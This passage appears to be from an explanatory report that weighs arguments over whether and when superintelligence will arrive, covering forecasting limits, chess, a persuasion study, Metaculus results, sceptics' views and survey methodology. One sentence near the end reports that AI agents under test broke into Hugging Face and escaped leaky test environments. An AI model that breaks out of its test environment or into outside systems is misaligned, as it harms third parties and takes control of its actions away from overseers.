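A chaotic system limits prediction for everyone. In such a system a small error grows by doubling again and again, so a better measurement only delays the point at which the forecast becomes useless. If the error doubles every *d* days, starting with measurements *k* times better extends the forecast by

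*d* × log<sub>2</sub> *k* days.

If forecast errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by 2 × log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about 20 days. A millionfold improvement extends it by about 40. The real gains may be even smaller, because errors in small features such as individual storms double much faster. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting starting errors by 90% would extend useful forecasts of everyday weather outside the tropics by up to five days, to about 15.

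No amount of intelligence can overcome this limit on weather forecasting without better starting measurements or a way to alter the weather itself. But many goals don't require such predictions, and people already plan for weather they can't foresee.

Kelly also objects to "thinkism," his word for the belief that progress depends only on intelligence. He argues that cells take time to grow and that physicists can't learn what particles do without building a collider. Like the factory tests that delay a new memory chip, these experiments would slow a machine's progress, but they also slow people down. A machine could still gain by choosing its experiments better. Suppose one of 20 equally promising drugs works, and each trial takes a year. Researchers testing one drug at a time would take 10.5 years on average to find it. A machine that correctly narrowed the list to four would take 2.5 years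 on average.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor turned this kind of argument into a prediction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess but think that few real tasks leave so much room for improvement. They say many other tasks have a high "irreducible error" caused by chance, and people are already close to that limit. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

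Irreducible error has an exact meaning for forecasts. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

A better forecaster can reduce the error that comes from misjudging probabilities, but not the error that comes from chance. If the true probability of an event is 70 per cent, someone who always says 50 per cent will have an average squared error of 0.25, someone who says 60 per cent will average 0.22, and someone who says 70 per cent will average 0.21. Moving from 50 to 60 per cent therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement.

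However, the "true probability" depends on what the forecaster can find out. Forecasters may reasonably give a minister a 30 per cent chance of resigning when the minister has already decided to resign. A machine that read more, or drew better conclusions from what it read, could therefore reduce errors that people thought were irreducible.

AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Experts in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Since then, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters", people who predict events unusually well, and teams with better tools have outperformed individual superforecasters. Earlier records were therefore not the limit, but this doesn't tell us how much room is left, and AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting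 may be closer to its maximum than most fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended their general view that AI will change society gradually, like other technologies. In a later guide in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, they told readers not to adopt that view just because one product, GPT-5, had disappointed them. In May 2026 they and their colleagues wrote in the newsletter that evidence was mounting that AI agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They did not withdraw their prediction about forecasting and persuasion in either piece, and researchers have now tested machines at both.

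### Chess

In chess, the difference between the best people and the best machines is easy to express with the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. In 2025 the program Stockfish had a rating of about 3,650 on a leading list for chess programs. With a gap of 768 points, Carlsen at his best could expect

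1 / (1 + 10<sup>768/400</sup>) ≈ 0.012 points per game,

or about two draws and no wins in 100 games. Programs earn their ratings mostly against each other, so the two scales may not match exactly. But even if the real gap were only 500 points, he would score about five points in 100 games. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides from the University at Buffalo, calls such programs "vastly stronger than all human players" even on ordinary hardware.

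Chess ratings don't show how far people are from perfect play. A player who makes one mistake in 1,000 moves could lose regularly to one who makes none. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* therefore looks at handicaps. When machines first overtook the champions in the late 1990s, an extra pawn was enough to put the human back ahead. The handicap needed has since grown to about 2.4 pawns.

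Chess has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. The best programs may be getting close to it, since they draw most of their games against each other unless the organisers start them from unequal positions. But the ceiling is well above the level of the best human players, even though people had studied the game for centuries before machines overtook them.

### Persuasion

The most thorough comparison of people and machines at persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June 2026 that has since been revised. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told which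 kind of partner they had. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI persuaders were general language models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini.

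| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

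Most of the AI's lead seems to come from the amount it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. This fits Deutsch's view that machines would differ from people in speed and memory, but it also shows that speed can be enough to beat experts. The tie suggests that people may be near the limit of what a few short messages can achieve. The AI's lead might also be smaller in spoken conversation, where it couldn't deliver 300 words in a second.

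In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, overstates the case on persuasion when it describes their predictions as already false or soon to be. Their prediction about persuasion concerns people acting against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy needn't be against one's interests, and giving away a few pence is a very small sacrifice. But the results do weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction, that trained people are already close to the limit.

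The effects also faded. At follow-up, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. One conversation with a skilled AI is therefore far from mind control, though nobody has yet tested the effect of many conversations.

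### Forecasting

Geopolitical forecasting gives Narayanan and Kapoor more support. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or "bots". A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) reports the scores so far in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

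| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. The spring comparison was fairly large, with 297 scored questions according to Metaculus, so the bots have probably come close to the professionals. But the bots haven't clearly passed them, and the four best individual forecasters in the summer were people.

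AIs seem to do slightly better in individual competitions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Metaculus users had earlier put the chance of an AI winning at 15 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins. The software around a model also affects its results. In the spring cup, an AI from the company Preseen came third, while a simpler bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

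The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who has worked with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that he thinks they are now close. He also mentions a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute that found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test.

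We would expect to see this whether AI was approaching a ceiling it shares with humans or was about to overtake them. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. If the bots instead stay level with them for several years while improving at other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor will have good evidence for a ceiling.

There are reasons to expect only modest gains from greater intelligence. In 2010 Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets, in which people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent for American football and 6 per cent for film revenues. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues try to keep games unpredictable, for instance by limiting what teams can pay players. Goel and his colleagues had tested this objection by looking only at games between good and bad teams,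 and the markets' advantage was still small. Geopolitical questions leave more room for forecasting skill, and Metaculus's professional forecasters improve on a naive guess by about three times as much as the markets did in football.

Astral Codex Ten makes a rough guess at how far machines could surpass humans at forecasting geopolitical events. On its scale, professionals score about 35, the best human team scores 40 to 50, and a forecaster who was certain and right every time would score 100. Comparisons with past progress in forecasting and chess suggest that machines might level off between 56 and 85. If a betting market gave an event a 50 per cent chance and the event then happened, such a machine would on average have given it a chance of between 54 and 62 per cent. Several of these figures are guesses, but they show that machines could clearly beat every human forecaster and still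 be unsure about most events.

Machines already have a large advantage in speed. One company's AI took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance of halving the number of colds in the United States by 2040. Its estimate was 7 per cent, while a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10 per cent. Human superforecasters may take weeks over such a question, so an AI that is only as accurate as they are could still answer thousands of questions they would never have time for.

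### Whether capped fields would rule out superintelligence

These fields have no common limit at human level. In chess, any limit is far above human level. Machines have surpassed experts at persuading people by text, although mainly by writing more and faster. Everyday weather forecasting has a limit that nobody can pass. Geopolitical forecasting may have one close to the level of the best human teams, but the 2026 results aren't enough to tell.

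The definition of superintelligence allows some exceptions, so fields in which nothing can do much better than the best people count against its possibility only if there are many of them. Yudkowsky's version also allows the machine to tie with the best people, or beat them only narrowly, in any field where it performs as well as possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor think fields with little room for improvement are common, but they name only two. Chance limits forecasting because events may turn out differently from what anyone could reasonably expect, but it has much less influence on whether a proof is correct or a program works. Mathematics and programming could have other limits, such as the exponential amount of computation needed to search for proofs, but a critic would have to show that these limits also lie close to the human level.

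Many tasks, including investment, business and war, involve forecasts, so a ceiling in forecasting would affect them too. But a small advantage can be decisive if it applies often enough. Suppose a machine has a 54 per cent chance of winning each contest against a person, and the contests are independent. It would lose almost half of them, but over 1,001 contests it would have a better than 99 per cent chance of winning the majority.

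## Arguments that superintelligence is far off

Paul Allen, Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Andrej Karpathy, some of the best-known sceptics about AI, have each argued that machines lack something important and that supplying it will take a long time. They are easy to mistake for people who think superintelligence is impossible, but to show that, they would also have to show that nobody can ever supply what is missing, and none of them believes that.

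### Allen's complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that the Singularity would arrive around 2045. They argued that faster computers would not be enough without far better software. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these by 2045.

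Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to get any further, so progress slows down. Suppose that understanding the brain takes 20 steps, the first step takes two years, and each later step takes 10 per cent longer than the one before. The total is

2 × (1.1<sup>20</sup> − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 115 years,

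compared with 40 years if every step took two. The brake nearly triples the time, but scientists still finish.

The complexity brake would make superintelligence impossible only if it stopped research altogether before the last step and every route to superintelligence depended on that research. Allen and Greaves suppose that a singularity "might one day occur" but think it "will be a very long time coming".

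Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that engineers can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. Biologists still can't model even a roundworm this way. But Cannon was right that useful software doesn't require a theory of the brain, since developers have built language models without one. Their approach is closest to Allen's third route, creating something from scratch. Allen's prediction could still come true, because 2045 is 19 years away, but the brake now looks like a weaker reason to believe it.

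### LeCun and the limits of text

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, he said that large language models, which are one kind of neural network, are very limited and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

One of his arguments compares a model's training text with what a small child sees. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives his figures. A typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second:

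16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

The child has therefore taken in about twice as much data, nearly all of it about the physical world. The ratio depends on the model. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports 30 trillion tokens, which would be 90 terabytes of text and would take a person 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day.

However, counting bytes is a poor way to measure what someone can learn. Each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before, so most of the 115 terabytes is repetition. Children blind from birth also grow up intelligent without this visual data. And if video contains something essential that text leaves out, developers can train networks on video.

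LeCun is trying to do something like that at his company, AMI Labs. His alternative to language models is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token, whereas a JEPA model might be given a video with part hidden and predict a summary of the missing part. It can learn that a dropped cup will fall without predicting the colour of every pixel. LeCun hopes that such "world models" will let machines anticipate events and plan.

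His claim therefore applies only to one kind of machine. It would rule out superintelligence altogether only if every other kind failed too, and he has founded a company on the assumption that another kind will work.

LeCun repeated his doubts in November 2026. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered that there were still no cars that could drive themselves everywhere a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old can do.

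One person who replied to LeCun pointed out that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, and another that self-driving taxis already carry passengers. LeCun's examples also mix thinking with physical skill, and a superintelligence could be physically clumsy. But he was right that Musk had gone too far, because a proof in one field, produced with a mathematician's help, doesn't establish that a machine greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Both sides were arguing about what machines can do now, so their points don't help much in estimating how long the remaining progress to superintelligence will take.

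### Marcus and unreliable reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for many years that neural networks reason unreliably, especially about cases unlike their training data. In 2025 he drew attention to an experiment at Apple in which leading models tried the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models could solve it with a few discs but failed at around eight, although the same simple procedure works for any number.

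Eight discs take 255 moves, so even a small error rate is a serious problem. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it finishes with probability

0.99<sup>255</sup> ≈ 0.08.

If it gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 0.77. Long tasks are harder still, because they can involve many thousands of steps. This is a good reason to doubt that a system that does well in short tests is ready to replace people.

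But the same calculation shows how much a tenfold cut in errors can help. Unreliability would rule out superintelligence only if there were some error rate that no design could get below, and no check could catch the remaining mistakes. In mathematics, checking already works well. A computer can check a proof written in the language Lean and reject any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones, so a prover that often makes mistakes can still produce a sound proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, writes that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Lean version of the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody has an equally strict checker for business plans or medical diagnoses.

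Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, which assumes that a better design could reason more reliably. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that it is not yet true that machines are superintelligent, "though presumably true eventually".

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, said in October 2025 that it would take about ten years to build AI agents that a company could use like an employee or an intern. In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that agents couldn't remember what someone had told them, couldn't use a computer well enough and weren't intelligent enough.

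He based the figure on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions turn out right or wrong, and on his sense that the remaining problems were difficult but "tractable". On balance, he said, it "just feels like a decade".

Andrej Karpathy's career illustrates why capable agents can take longer to build than people expect. In his early days at OpenAI, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent started by pressing keys at random, which hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now start from a language model, which already contains a great deal of knowledge about web pages, and this works much better. Karpathy thinks researchers have several times tried to build complete agents before the necessary groundwork existed.

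Within three months Karpathy had changed his mind about existing agents. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he wrote about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80 per cent to agents in December. He warned that they still made the "subtle conceptual errors" of a hasty junior programmer. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) reports that in February an agent took 30 minutes to build a video-analysis tool that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He still thought agents needed human direction and judgement.

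In May Karpathy joined Anthropic, where his job was to use Claude to speed up research on training new models (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). By October he was writing that AI could do in weeks some work that would once have taken experienced professionals years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him as saying that a small group of professionals was feeling "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". Working at Anthropic may have shown him more than outsiders can see, but it also gives him a stake in the company's success.

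None of these later statements gives a new date for AGI, and faster programming doesn't mean that agents have learned to remember. But if Karpathy's view of agents changed completely in three months, his ten-year estimate, which rests on the same sort of intuition, could be wrong by many years in either direction. AGI would be impossible only if no engineer could ever build at least one of the missing abilities, and Karpathy calls the problems "surmountable". His estimate was also for AGI, so superintelligence could take longer.

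### How surveys mix "late" with "never"

Survey respondents, unlike individual sceptics, can only answer the questions they are given. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters conducted in April and May. Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then said when they expected this to happen, assuming that it happened at all.

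The median expert gave it an 80 per cent chance and, if it happened, a median year of 2050. The chance by 2050 is therefore roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The experts also gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, again assuming it happened before 2100. Multiplying these by 0.80 gives a chance of about 20 per cent each for the years up to 2039, 2039 to 2050, 2050 to 2065, 2065 to 2100, and "after 2100 or never".

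The报告 claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition "if it happens". Without that condition, the chance of AGI doesn't reach 50 per cent until about 2057 or 2058, assuming the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions, and the same expert may not have given both. Suppose three experts give a 100, 80 and 50 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it happens, a 50, 20 and 90 per cent chance that it happens by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives 40 per cent, but multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 50, 16 and 45 per cent, with a median of 45.

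The last 20 per cent can't be broken down by reason. An expert who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AGI is impossible gives the same answer as one who is certain it will come eventually but sees a one-in-five chance of it taking until the next century. The 20 per cent also includes the chance that a war ends AI research, or that a panel can't agree on whether a machine qualifies. The definition requires the AI to cost no more than five times as much as a human worker doing the same job, so a machine that could do everything at ten times the cost wouldn't count as AGI.

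The definition is demanding in other ways, since the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. But such a system would still fall short of superintelligence, so the chance that superintelligence never arrives could be higher than the survey suggests.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked a similar question and received answers from 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. Some gave the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and others gave the chance by particular years. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

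The combined forecast uses gamma distributions, curves that always reach 100 per cent eventually, so it assigns no probability to "never", whatever the researchers believed. A researcher who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of "never" could express this only through very late dates or low probabilities, and the curve would then treat the 30 per cent as a long delay.

Adding a "never" box doesn't completely solve the problem. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, 28 of 170 respondents ticked "never" instead of naming a year by which human-level AI would be 90 per cent likely. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out when they calculated the typical dates. Ticking the box also didn't have to mean "impossible", because someone who thought the chance would level off at 85 per cent should have ticked it too.

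Metaculus asks its users to forecast the date of the first general AI system. In February 2026 they gave a 25 per cent chance by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). Users spread their probability across a range of dates and can leave some of it for after the last date. That remainder covers both "never" and "very late". The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also groups the two together, but with a different cut-off.

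The Metaculus dates may be early for other reasons. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI. It also criticises the definition of AGI used, which requires some skill with robots but doesn't test the ability to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. A system could meet this definition and still be unable to do most office jobs.

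Few forecasts address superintelligence directly. Sentinel, a forecasting group, asked its members in which year an AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, if there were no catastrophe and neither governments nor developers slowed progress. They gave a range of 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2039. The question assumes that this will happen eventually, so the result can't count as evidence against the view that it never will.

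### What each verdict means for precaution

People who think superintelligence is probably impossible have less to lose on average than people who are sure it will come, but they may have more reason to start preparing for it now.

Suppose superintelligence would cause a loss of 1,000 units if it arrived in an unprepared world, and a safety programme costs 4 units. Starting the programme today would halve the loss, while starting it in 30 years would cut the loss by 80 per cent, because researchers would know much more about the machines. Vera is 95 per cent sure superintelligence is impossible, but thinks that if she is wrong, it will arrive in ten years. Omar is certain it will arrive in forty years. Both want to minimise the expected total of costs and losses.

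| | Start now | Wait 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | 4 + 0.05 × 500 = 29 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 |
| Omar | 4 + 500 = 504 | 4 + 200 = 204 |

Vera should start now. If she waits and superintelligence is possible, the programme will come 20 years too late. If nothing has happened after ten years, she will conclude that it is impossible and save the 4 units. Omar faces a far larger loss, but if he can pay for only one programme, he should wait and learn.

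The difference comes from when superintelligence might arrive. If Vera thought that superintelligence, if possible, would take forty years, waiting would be better for her too, at 4 + 0.05 × 200 = 14 units instead of 29. With her original view, starting now is better than doing nothing unless she is more than 99.2 per cent sure that superintelligence is impossible.

These figures are invented, and other figures would give different answers. If an early programme prevented only 5 per cent of the loss, Vera would be paying 4 units to save an average of 2.5. Preparation can also do harm. Marcus argues that a decade of warnings about extinction has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in more money after each warning. If he is right, some precautions do considerable harm on top of the money spent on them.

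Omar's case for waiting is also fragile because it requires him to be certain of the date. Real forecasts of a distant arrival nearly always leave some chance of an early one. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if at all, but the same answers imply about a 20 per cent chance by 2039. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil argued for the later timeline. His median for the full automation of work is 2040, yet he gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts that chance above 50 per cent. Even on Erdil's figure, waiting 30 years would be a serious risk.

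Some preparation, such as negotiating treaties or training specialists, also takes decades. If starting early would reduce Omar's eventual loss from 200 to 190, it would be worth another 4 units even though most of the work could wait.

Less capable systems can cause harm whether superintelligence is impossible or only far off. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says that such incidents don't worry him, because the agents did what people had asked them to do and escaped only from "leaky" test environments. He calls the incidents "totally preventable", but preventing them still requires better security, which would be just as necessary if superintelligence were impossible.

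## What evidence would separate "never" from "not yet"

A superintelligence would disprove the claim that none will ever exist, but only once it existed. The claim that one will eventually exist is harder to disprove, because one could still arrive next year no matter how long people have waited. Other evidence can make either claim more or less probable, and Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

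### What 70 years of waiting mean

Let *q* be the probability, before any waiting, that superintelligence is possible, in the sense that people would get there if they kept trying. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, so that the average wait is 1/*r* years. After *t* years without it, the probability that it is possible is

*q*e<sup>−*rt*</sup> / (1 − *q* + *q*e<sup>−*rt*</sup>).

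The factor e<sup>−*rt*</sup> is the chance that superintelligence, if it is possible, would still not have arrived. The term 1 − *q* is the chance that it is impossible, in which case it would not have arrived either.

AI research became a field at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 people had waited 70 years. The table shows the results for someone who began with *q* = 0.9.

| Average wait if it is possible | Probability that it is possible after 70 years | After 140 years |
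|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 50 years | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 200 years | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 years | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Waiting is a good way to test whether superintelligence is coming soon, but a poor way to tell whether it is far off or impossible. Someone who expected it within a couple of decades should by now have serious doubts, while someone who expected it to take a thousand years has almost no reason to change their mind.

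Most people don't know the average wait for superintelligence. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 45 per cent probability to an average wait of 50 years, 45 per cent to one of 200 years and 10 per cent to "never". If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2026, those probabilities become 21, 60 and 19 per cent. The probability of "never" has nearly doubled, but that of the 200-year wait has risen by more percentage points, because a long delay explains the absence of superintelligence almost as well as impossibility does.

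The formula also assumes that the machine was as likely to arrive in 1957 as in 2025, which is hard to believe given the computers of 1957. If nobody had a real chance before 2012, when neural networks began to recognise photographs well, only 14 of the 70 years count. With an average wait of 50 years, the probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.87.

### Patients who never relapse

Medical statisticians have a similar problem. After treatment for cancer, some patients will never relapse and others will relapse sooner or later, but in the meantime both groups are well. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, use a "cure model" that dates from around 1950. It gives the share of patients who are still well at time *t* as

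*S*(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*)*S*<sub>0</sub>(*t*),

where *p* is the cured share and *S*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the share of the uncured who have not relapsed yet. If *p* is 1 − *q* and *S*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, this is the bottom line of the formula for superintelligence.

Suppose a treatment cures 40 per cent of patients and the rest relapse at a constant rate, after five years on average. Three years after treatment, 73 per cent are still well. A doctor who assumed they were all cured would estimate the cure rate at nearly twice its true value. After 20 years, 41 per cent are still well, so the same assumption would overestimate the cure rate by only about one percentage point.

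So the cured share is reliable only if the study has lasted long enough for nearly all the uncured to relapse. A flat survival curve doesn't guarantee this, because late relapses may still come. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging the curve by eye can lead to overestimating the cured share. Silva-Resende and colleagues list several working rules instead. Under one, follow-up is long enough when a patient who is still well has a 95 per cent chance of being cured. Applied to superintelligence with *q* = 0.9, that rule would require people to wait about 257 years if the average wait is 50 years, and more than 1,000 if it is 200.

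Doctors also have data that forecasters of AI lack, because they follow hundreds of patients and see how long relapse usually takes. There is only one human history, and superintelligence has not arrived in it, so there is no arrival from which to estimate *r*. Forecasters therefore have to use judgement for both *q* and *r*.

### Davidson's priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to make that judgement more rigorous. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI, and he asks what that person should have believed in 2021. By AGI he means programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than a human's cost.

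Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance of an event from past trials. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and, after 64 failures, about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks that 50 per cent is far too high for an ambitious research project. Based on how often comparable projects have succeeded, he prefers a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. Each failure suggests that the task is harder than it looked, so in his usual version a first-year chance of 1/*X* falls to 1/(*X* + *n*) in the year after *n* failures.

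This model implies that AGI will arrive eventually if research continues. Davidson therefore adds the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, which becomes more probable with each year that passes without AGI. If that probability starts at 20 per cent in 1956, it grows as follows.

| First-year chance if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 23% |
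| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 50 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |

With a fixed rate of 2 per cent a year, the earlier formula would raise the same 20 per cent to 47 per cent by 2020. Davidson's table gives 37 per cent for a first-year chance of 1 in 50. His figure is lower because his model treats failure partly as evidence that the rate is low.

Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible also has little effect on his near-term forecasts. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, starting with a 20 per cent probability that AGI is impossible lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.2 per cent. A person who thinks AGI is impossible and one who thinks it is centuries away would make nearly the same predictions for the next ten years, so what happens in those years will do little to settle their disagreement.

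Davidson's central forecast starts by giving "impossible" a 10 per cent probability, which he chose by intuition. He also regards the 67 per cent in the last row as implausibly high, and treats that as a reason to reject a first-year chance of 1 in 10. That is reasonable for someone who already thinks that 64 years of failure are weak evidence of impossibility, but the model then can't be used to show that they are, because its inputs depend partly on that belief.

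A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post about the framework, objects that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson replies in his report that the trials needn't be literally real as long as they produce a sensible spread of arrival dates, which he thinks they do. The report deliberately leaves out theorems from computer science and claims about physical limits, so his 10 per cent is a starting point for someone who has not yet considered the arguments of Landgrebe and Smith or van Rooij, not a judgement on those arguments.

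### What a milestone can add

Intermediate results can change the odds much faster than waiting can. Suppose someone puts the probability that superintelligence is possible at 0.69, and a machine then does something eight times as likely if superintelligence is possible as if it is not. The odds rise from about 2.2 to 1 to about 17.8 to 1, a probability of 0.95.

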